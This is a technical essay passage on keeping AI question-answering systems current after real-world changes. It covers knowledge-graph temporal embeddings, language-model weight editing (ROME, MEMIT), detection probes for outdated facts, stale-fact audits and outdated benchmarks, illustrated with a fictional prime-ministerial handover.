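Another solution is to use temporal embeddings, which make time part of the fact. *Matched Excess-Outranker Regularization for Candidate-Set Interference in Continual Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2026) gives the example of HyTE, which assigns each timestamp its own plane and projects entities and relations onto it before scoring. Silva can then score highest for 1 March and Okoro for 21 March. The model still needs training on the new triple, but that training doesn't have to overwrite the old one.

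The safest routine is probably to retrain an ordinary embedding on a schedule, from a copy of the graph that contains only current facts. Between retrainings, a system can use the vectors to suggest candidates and check each one against the graph. A search for politicians in similar posts would then drop Silva, though it might still fail to suggest Okoro.

### Editing the weights of a language model

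Methods for editing weights grew out of attempts to find where a model stores a fact. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues traced which internal activations in GPT-2 determined how it completed factual sentences, and found that feed-forward layers near the middle of the network mattered most. Their method, ROME, treats such a layer as a table that maps keys to values. When the model processes "The prime minister of Velia is", the layer receives a key **k** that represents Velia and produces a value **v** that leads later layers to produce "Ana Silva". ROME calculates a value **v**\* that would lead to "Ben Okoro" and changes the layer's weight matrix *W* to a matrix *Ŵ* for which *Ŵ***k** = **v**\*. Of all such matrices, it picks the one that least changes the layer's response to other keys. MEMIT, a later method from the same group, spreads the change over several layers and can make thousands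 of edits at once.

Early tests used invented changes, such as making Albert Einstein a biologist. *WikiFactDiff* (Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues, 2024) uses real changes, found by comparing Wikidata on 4 January 2021 and 27 February 2023. EMERGE also compares snapshots, but the edits in WikiFactDiff are meant for a model's weights. The dataset groups triples by subject and relation and labels each triple new, obsolete or static. Only about 10% of its 327,688 updates replace one value with another. Most add a relation to an existing entity or describe a new entity, and 2,798 end a fact without replacing it, as when an office falls vacant.

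Existing methods could handle only replacements, so Ammar Khodja and colleagues tested 10,412 of those on GPT-J, a model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters. They compared the probabilities that the model gave to the new and the old answer. They also tried simply putting the new fact in front of the question:

| Method | New answer likelier than old, rephrased sentence | Lead of new answer, original sentence | Lead of new answer, rephrased sentence |
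|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 44.4% | −1.4 points | −1.3 points |
| ROME | 98.0% | 95.5 points | 59.5 points |
| MEMIT | 94.4% | 87.4 points | 42.1 points |
| Fact in the prompt | 93.3% | 58.6 points | 30.8 points |

ROME looks very good here and has little effect on similar facts about other entities. However, the prompt did nearly as well on the first measure without changing the model. ROME took about five seconds per edit, and the edit was much weaker when the wording changed.

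A second study had far less encouraging results. In *DyKnow*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2024) asked 24 models 130 questions about heads of state and government, athletes' teams and company leaders, and compared the answers with Wikidata as of December 2023. They phrased each question three ways and counted a fact as correct if any of the three answers was current. GPT-4 did best, with 80% correct and 13% outdated, while GPT-2 had 26% correct and 42% outdated. These models are all old now, but newer models also stop learning at their training cutoff.

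Mousavi and colleagues then tried to correct the outdated answers of four models. Besides ROME and MEMIT, they tested two methods that leave the weights alone. SERAC stores new facts outside the model and uses a classifier to decide when one applies. IKE puts the right fact and some worked examples in the prompt. The scores combine success on the original question with success on rephrased versions:

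| Model | Outdated facts | ROME | MEMIT | SERAC | IKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 54 | 17% | 33% | 4% | 49% |
| GPT-J | 60 | 11% | 83% | 0% | 97% |
| Llama-2 Chat | 48 | 4% | 77% | 36% | 18% |
| Mistral Instruct | 41 | 0% | 0% | – | 92% |

Mousavi and colleagues judged the methods very limited, which is fair for ROME and SERAC but too harsh for MEMIT on two of the models. More worryingly, nobody could have predicted the results on one model from those on another. After an edit by ROME or MEMIT, Mistral Instruct no longer produced meaningful text. IKE's scores are a best case because the researchers gave it the right fact for every question.

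ROME scored 98% on GPT-J in one study and 11% in the other, but the two studies tested it differently. Ammar Khodja and colleagues measured each update separately and counted it as a success if the new answer was more likely than the old one, even if the model would have written something else. Mousavi and colleagues applied dozens of edits and checked what the models wrote. They varied the number of edits only on GPT-2 and Llama-2 Chat, and on both models ROME got much worse as the edits accumulated. Someone keeping a model current on world politics would also need it to write correct answers after many edits.

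Work since then has moved to much longer series of edits. *WikiBigEdit* (2025) tests lifelong editing, where updates keep arriving. Its comparison system stores each new question and answer outside the model and retrieves the closest matches. Over 500,000 updates, retrieving more matches did not change this system's accuracy on the stored questions, but it helped with rephrased questions and questions that required several facts.

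### Whether an edit reaches related facts

An edit that changes how a model completes "The prime minister of Velia is" should also change its answers to "Which office does Ben Okoro hold?" and "Who is married to Velia's prime minister?" Cohen, Biran and colleagues tested this in 2023 with RippleEdits, a set of about 5,000 edits with questions about their consequences. The editing methods did not consistently change related facts, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than any of them.

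MQuAKE, which Zhong, Wu and colleagues published the same year, tests edited models with questions that use an edited fact as one step in a chain. The models usually recalled the new fact when asked directly but did very badly on the chains. This is understandable, because ROME changes the layer's response to a key for Velia, and that calculation doesn't cover Okoro's own entry, his wife or the security council.

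Two systems from 2024 use a graph to make up for this. In GMeLLo, a language model turns each edit into a triple and each question into a graph query, so linked facts are looked up in the graph and the weights don't change. OneEdit applies each edit to both the graph and the weights, after checking the graph for a conflicting earlier edit and rolling it back. In Velia, it would undo an edit that named the finance minister before adding one for Okoro. OneEdit keeps the graph and weights in sync, but the edited weights can still fail on related questions. GMeLLo's main risk is that the model writes the wrong query.

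### Detecting outdated knowledge inside a model

Before editing a model or looking up a fact, it helps to know which of the model's answers are likely to be out of date. The model's confidence doesn't indicate which ones are. A model that learned Silva's name from two years of articles gives it confidently, whether or not it is still correct. Elbadry and colleagues tested methods based on uncertainty, consistency and signs of correctness, and the methods' average scores for detecting changed facts were between 0.49 and 0.56, about the same as guessing.

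The researchers had more success with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations as the model begins its answer. They trained it on facts labelled as changed or unchanged since the model's cutoff. On other facts, it scored between 0.80 and 0.93 across six models.

No model can know about an event after its training, so the probe must rely on signs that a fact was likely to change, such as how often an office changed hands before. A formula based only on that rate scored 0.71, while the probe scored 0.91 on the same questions, so the activations contain more information than the turnover rate. When Elbadry and colleagues gave two models the same question about an office that had changed hands between their cutoffs, the older model almost always got the higher score. But each model had its own probe, trained on its own labels, which may account for part of the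 difference.

The probe could help decide which answers to check. When only 20% of the questions could be looked up, it caught 63% of the outdated answers, compared with 49% for the turnover formula and 45% for a measure of the model's uncertainty. However, it doesn't supply the new name, it needs access to the model's activations, and nobody has tested it on models above 9 billion parameters. It also did worse on facts that rarely appear with dates in training text, so it would probably be less reliable for a village mayor than for a prime minister.

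A system doesn't need the probe for an office that the graph covers, because it can easily look up every answer. The probe makes more sense for facts outside the graph, where each check requires a web search.

### When a weight edit is worth making

If the graph is current, editing the model's weights is rarely worthwhile. A triple supplied in the prompt or retrieved by a lookup takes effect at once, applies to every model that uses the graph, and keeps its dates and source. KARLA, for instance, followed changes to its graph without further training. An edit to the weights doesn't record when a fact stops being true, and it has to be repeated for each model and whenever the fact changes, such as after an election. Users of most commercial models also can't edit the weights.

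The main exception is a model that has to work without the graph, such as one that Velia's diplomats run offline on a laptop. Even then, a short list of current officeholders in the prompt is worth trying first. Weight editing becomes reasonable when the list is too long for the prompt or the model keeps giving outdated answers despite it.

If a developer edits the model's weights, the graph can supply the edits by listing the facts that have changed since the model's cutoff. The developer should apply them in one batch, using a method designed for many edits, and test the result on rephrased questions, related facts and facts that shouldn't have changed. Starting each update from the original weights also seems wise. When Okoro leaves office, the developer can then edit his successor's name into a copy of those weights, instead of into weights already edited to replace Silva with Okoro.

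## Testing the whole system after an update

Questioning the finished system as a user would is the simplest way to find out whether an update has reached every copy of the old fact. Testing the search step alone isn't enough. In 13 of 42 comparisons, Murshed found that ranking memory policies by their first search result gave the opposite order to ranking them by the accuracy of their final answers.

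Six questions cover the handover. On 21 March, the right answers are:

| What it tests | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Current holder | "Who is prime minister of Velia?" | Ben Okoro |
| Holder on a past date | "Who was prime minister of Velia on 1 March 2026?" | Ana Silva |
| Conclusion that should disappear | "Does Ana Silva chair the security council?" | No |
| Conclusion that should survive | "Is Ana Silva a member of the security council?" | Yes |
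| Unrelated fact | "What is the capital of Velia?" | The same as before the update |
| Short name | "Is Silva a member of the security council?" | Yes |

The third and fourth questions belong together, since a system that answers "no" to everything about Silva would pass the third.

Asking the same questions before the update also helps. If the system already answers "Ben Okoro" while the graph still lists Silva, it is getting the name from somewhere else, so the question doesn't test the graph. After the update, testers should ask each question both in a new conversation and in one that began on 18 March, where the old answer is still in the prompt.

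A program that marks answers by exact text match can reject correct ones. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, give the example of a question about what the Australian dollar is called. The answer key has "AUD", so exact matching would mark "Australian dollar" wrong. For Velia, the marking program should accept "Okoro" as well as "Ben Okoro", but it should reject an answer that names both Okoro and Silva as the current prime minister.

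### Tracing a wrong answer

To trace a fault, a developer needs a log of each graph query and its result, the retrieved passages, the final prompt and the answer. The edit log and the rule engine's log are also useful.

| Wrong answer | Inspect first | Record that would confirm the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Silva is prime minister. | The graph | Silva's statement has no end date, or it still has preferred rank. |
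| Okoro was prime minister on 1 March, or nobody was. | The stored history | Silva's statement is gone, or the exported copy lacks its dates. |
| Silva chairs the council. | The rule engine | The old conclusion is still in the store, and the engine last ran before the edit of 20 March. |
| Silva isn't a member. | The rule engine | The engine removed her seat and never restored it, although the graph still lists her as party leader. |
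| The capital has changed. | The step that writes edits | The edit log has a change to the capital, with the report of the handover as its source. |
| The answer is right for "Ana Silva" and wrong for "Silva". | Name matching | The software matched "Silva" to another person or to nobody. |

If that record is correct, the developer can check the prompt next. Suppose the graph query returns Okoro but the answer is still "Silva". If the prompt contains only Silva's name, that suggests an old index or a saved result. If it contains both names, an outdated passage probably contradicts the triple, and the developer can remove the passage and ask again. If it contains only Okoro's name, the model did not use it.

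### Estimating the share of stale facts

These tests check one update. To find out how much of the whole graph is stale, maintainers need an audit:

1. List the facts that the graph presents as current and that could have changed.
2. Draw a random sample from the list.
3. Have people check each fact against sources outside the graph, all for the same date.
4. Divide the number of stale facts by the size of the sample.

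If 20 of 400 sampled facts are stale, the estimate is 5%. Another sample would give a slightly different figure, so the result needs an interval. Marchesin and Silvello (2024), in *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Knowledge Graph Accuracy*, recommend the Wilson interval:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the share found in the sample, *n* is the sample size, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.05 and *n* = 400, the interval runs from about 3.3% to 7.6%.

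The usual textbook formula gives 2.9% to 7.1%, which is close enough here, but it is unreliable when errors are rare or the sample is small. In one of Marchesin and Silvello's examples, 90% of a graph's facts were correct, but a sample of 30 happened to contain no errors. The textbook formula put the accuracy at exactly 100%, while the Wilson interval ran from 88.7% to 100%. So an auditor who finds no stale facts among 30 can't rule out that a tenth of the graph is stale.

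Annotators can check facts faster when several are about the same entity, because they only have to identify it once. Gao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Knowledge Graph Accuracy Evaluation*, estimated that an annotator needs 45 seconds to identify the entity a fact refers to and 25 seconds to check the fact. At that rate, 400 facts about 400 entities would take almost eight hours. They therefore sampled entities, favouring those with more facts, and checked up to ten facts about each. On a graph about films, 178 facts about 24 entities took 1.4 hours, while 174 facts about 174 entities took 3.5 hours. The margin of error was about 5 percentage points in both cases.

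The saving may be smaller for stale facts. When nobody maintains an entry, several of its facts are likely to be out of date together, so checking more of them adds little information. The interval also has to account for this grouping, which the formula above doesn't do.

Language models are cheaper than human annotators for checking facts. But when Marchesin, Silvello and Alonso (2024) used them to audit DBpedia in *Utility-Oriented Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation with Limited Annotations*, the models did about as well as low-quality human annotators and tended to overestimate the graph's accuracy. They would probably do worse on stale facts, since a model trained while Silva was in office is likely to approve the triple that says she still is. Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello used the models more safely. They sorted facts into groups using the models' predictions, then estimated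 accuracy from a sample of each group. This cut costs by 11% to 54% without relying on the predictions being correct.

### Old facts and popular facts

Gao and colleagues propose a method for auditing a growing graph that keeps the earlier result for the old facts and samples only the new ones. It assumes that the graph changes only by additions and that a fact once judged correct stays correct. That is reasonable for birthplaces, but if an auditor approved Silva's triple in 2024, the method would still count it as correct on 18 March 2026, whether or not it was still true.

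Suppose a graph has 900,000 old facts and 100,000 new ones. Last year's audit found that 2% of the old facts were stale. Nobody has checked them since, and 10% are now stale, compared with 1% of the new facts.

| What the auditor uses | Estimated stale share |
|---|---|
| A sample of new facts | 1% |
| A sample of new facts and last year's result for old ones | 1.9% |
| New samples of both | 9.1% |

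A weekly audit like Apple's can reveal this problem only if the sample can include facts that nobody has touched for years.

The share of stale facts also differs from the share of stale answers, because users ask about some facts far more than others. In a hypothetical graph of 10,000 offices, 200 prominent ones attract 90% of the questions. If 1% of the prominent entries and 5.1% of the rest are stale, then 5% of all the facts are stale, but only 1.4% of the answers are. If a round of elections then leaves 10% of the prominent entries out of date, the share of stale facts rises only to 5.2%, while the share of stale answers rises to 9.5%.

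Both figures are correct. An editor needs the first to decide how much work remains. Someone deciding whether to trust the system's answers needs the second, which an auditor can estimate by sampling logged user questions. But few of the sampled questions would be about village mayors, so the auditor would learn little about them.

### From the event to a correct answer

An audit gives the stale share on one day. Maintainers also need to know how long a change takes to reach users, and which part of the process is slow. Suppose Velia's system rebuilds its summaries every Sunday, and a user asks it to describe the current government:

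| Part | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Handover, 14 March | Newspaper report, 16 March | 2 days |
| Entry | Newspaper report, 16 March | Edit to the graph, 20 March | 4 days |
| Rebuilding | Edit to the graph, 20 March | New summary, 22 March | 2 days |
| Answering | New summary, 22 March | Correct answer, 22 March | Less than a day |

The total is eight days. A simple question about who is prime minister needs no summary, so the system could answer it correctly after six days. The maintainers can't make the newspaper report sooner, and rebuilding the summaries daily would save at most two days. Finding and approving the edit faster could save up to four days.

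To measure how long an update takes to reach the system's answers, software can send the same question every hour and record when the answer becomes correct and stays correct. One correct answer isn't enough, because a late report could change it back to the old one.

If each office changes hands λ times a year and each change takes *D* years on average to reach the graph, the share of offices that are stale at any moment is roughly λ*D*. With an average tenure of four years, λ is 0.25, so a stale share of 5% implies an average delay of 0.2 years, or 73 days. The interval from 3.3% to 7.6% corresponds to delays of about 48 to 111 days.

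An average delay of 73 days could mean that editors recorded nine changes in ten after a week and the tenth after 22 months. Maintainers should therefore report the median and the slowest tenth as well. They also have to include changes that are still unrecorded when the study ends, counting each delay as at least the time from the change to the end of the study, or the results will leave out the worst cases.

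### Question sets that have gone out of date

Developers often test a system on a published set of questions instead of writing their own. Two of the most popular sets are WebQSP, from 2016, and ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ), from 2018, which extends WebQSP with harder questions. Both rely on Freebase, which has not been updated since 2016 at the latest. Zhang and colleagues list nearly 30 recent systems whose developers used one or both sets. *Less but Sufficient*, published in November 2026, still uses both.

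Zhang and colleagues checked more than 1,000 questions and answers from 16 datasets, with two annotators reviewing each one. They judged only 52% of 100 sampled WebQSP answers and 49.3% of 300 sampled CWQ answers correct. The 95% confidence intervals are about 42% to 62% for WebQSP and 44% to 55% for CWQ.

It would be a mistake to conclude that half the answers are outdated, because the audit found several kinds of fault:

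- Some answers had gone out of date. For "Who is the president of Peru now?", WebQSP expects Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016.
- Others were never right. The key says that Andy Murray started playing tennis in "2005", although the question asks where.
- Some keys list only one of several correct answers.
- Some questions have no clear answer, such as what to do in Atlanta with children.

The paper doesn't count the faults by type and refers readers to supplementary files. Other evidence on how many of the faults are outdated answers is mixed. *Fine-tuned LLMs Know More, Hallucinate Less* (2023), which moved the WebQSP questions to Wikidata, reports that the answers to most of them had changed. An audit two years later found that about half were still correct, which is hard to reconcile with that report unless "changed" includes lists that had only grown. According to *Less but Sufficient*,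 only 10.3% of WebQSP questions have stored queries with a condition involving a date, a number, an order or the word "now". This suggests that outdated answers are a minority of the faults, though answers to questions without such a condition can also go out of date.

*Less but Sufficient* used question graphs prepared for an earlier system, RoG. These graphs are also a problem for testing updates because they leave out dates and numbers. A system tested on them cannot check whether Humala's term has ended.

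General question sets have aged too. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examined five that don't depend on a graph. Among the questions whose answers can change, 24% to 64% had an outdated answer in the key by July 2025. Depending on the model and the dataset, the model gave the current answer but was marked wrong on 8% to 24% of these questions. Updating a system could therefore lower its score. For example, a system that is marked correct on the question about Peru when it uses the last copy of Freebase would be marked wrong if it used a current graph.

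Even a benchmark with correct answers can be a poor test. FreebaseQA, the trivia set that Verga and colleagues altered for their experiments, had the highest accuracy in the audit, with 98.7% of sampled answers correct. But GPT-4o answered 90.4% of its questions without a graph, so a high score on the unaltered questions is poor evidence that a system has used one.

### Scoring against a graph that is itself behind

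The obvious fix is to take the answers from a graph that people still maintain. Zhang and colleagues did this with KGQAGen-10k, a set of 10,787 questions built from Wikidata. A language model writes each question along with a graph query, and software accepts the question only if the query returns the expected answer. They checked 300 of the questions by hand and found that 96% were accurate.

The query catches answers that the model invented, but not answers that are out of date in Wikidata. If somebody had generated a question about Velia's prime minister from the graph on 18 March, the answer in the key would be "Silva". A system that copied the same graph would be marked right, and one that took its answer from the newspaper would be marked wrong. More generally, if 5% of the values in the key are stale, a system that copies them scores 100% and a system that is always right scores 95%.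 Judging by Gader and Algergawy's sample, if the key came from Wikidata, correct answers about company chief executives would be marked wrong almost half the time.

A dated answer key avoids part of this problem. It stores, for example, "Ana Silva until 14 March 2026, then Ben Okoro", and each question has a date, so the key stays valid after the next election. The dates have to be precise enough to tell successive values apart. Murshed's labels come from Wikidata's validity years, and the benchmark leaves out any fact with more than one value in the same year. Testers can also save the system's answers and mark them several months later, when editors have had time to record the change. Somebody still has to check a sample by hand, because editors may never record some changes.

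Another option is to look up the answers when the test runs. If the question set includes graph queries, software can run them again. Without stored queries, updating the answers takes a great deal of manual work, as *CBench* (2021) points out. But rerunning a query on Wikidata brings back the circularity. Jiang and colleagues searched Wikipedia and the web for answers, and annotators judged 89.5% of a sample of 105 to be accurate. An answer key that is wrong about 10% of the time can't reliably measure a stale share of 5%. Saving the key from each run also helps testers tell whether a change in the score came from the system or from the key.

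Testing on a counterfactual graph, as in KARLA's test with swapped facts, avoids the lag because the graph is correct by definition. In a separate copy of Velia's graph, a developer could make an invented politician, Nora Vance, prime minister from 14 March, rerun the rules, rebuild the indexes and ask the six questions. No newspaper or training text mentions her as prime minister, so if the system names her, the name must have come from the graph. The developer can run this test without waiting for an election, but it can't show whether the real graph is up to date. Checking that still requires a dated key or an audit against outside sources.
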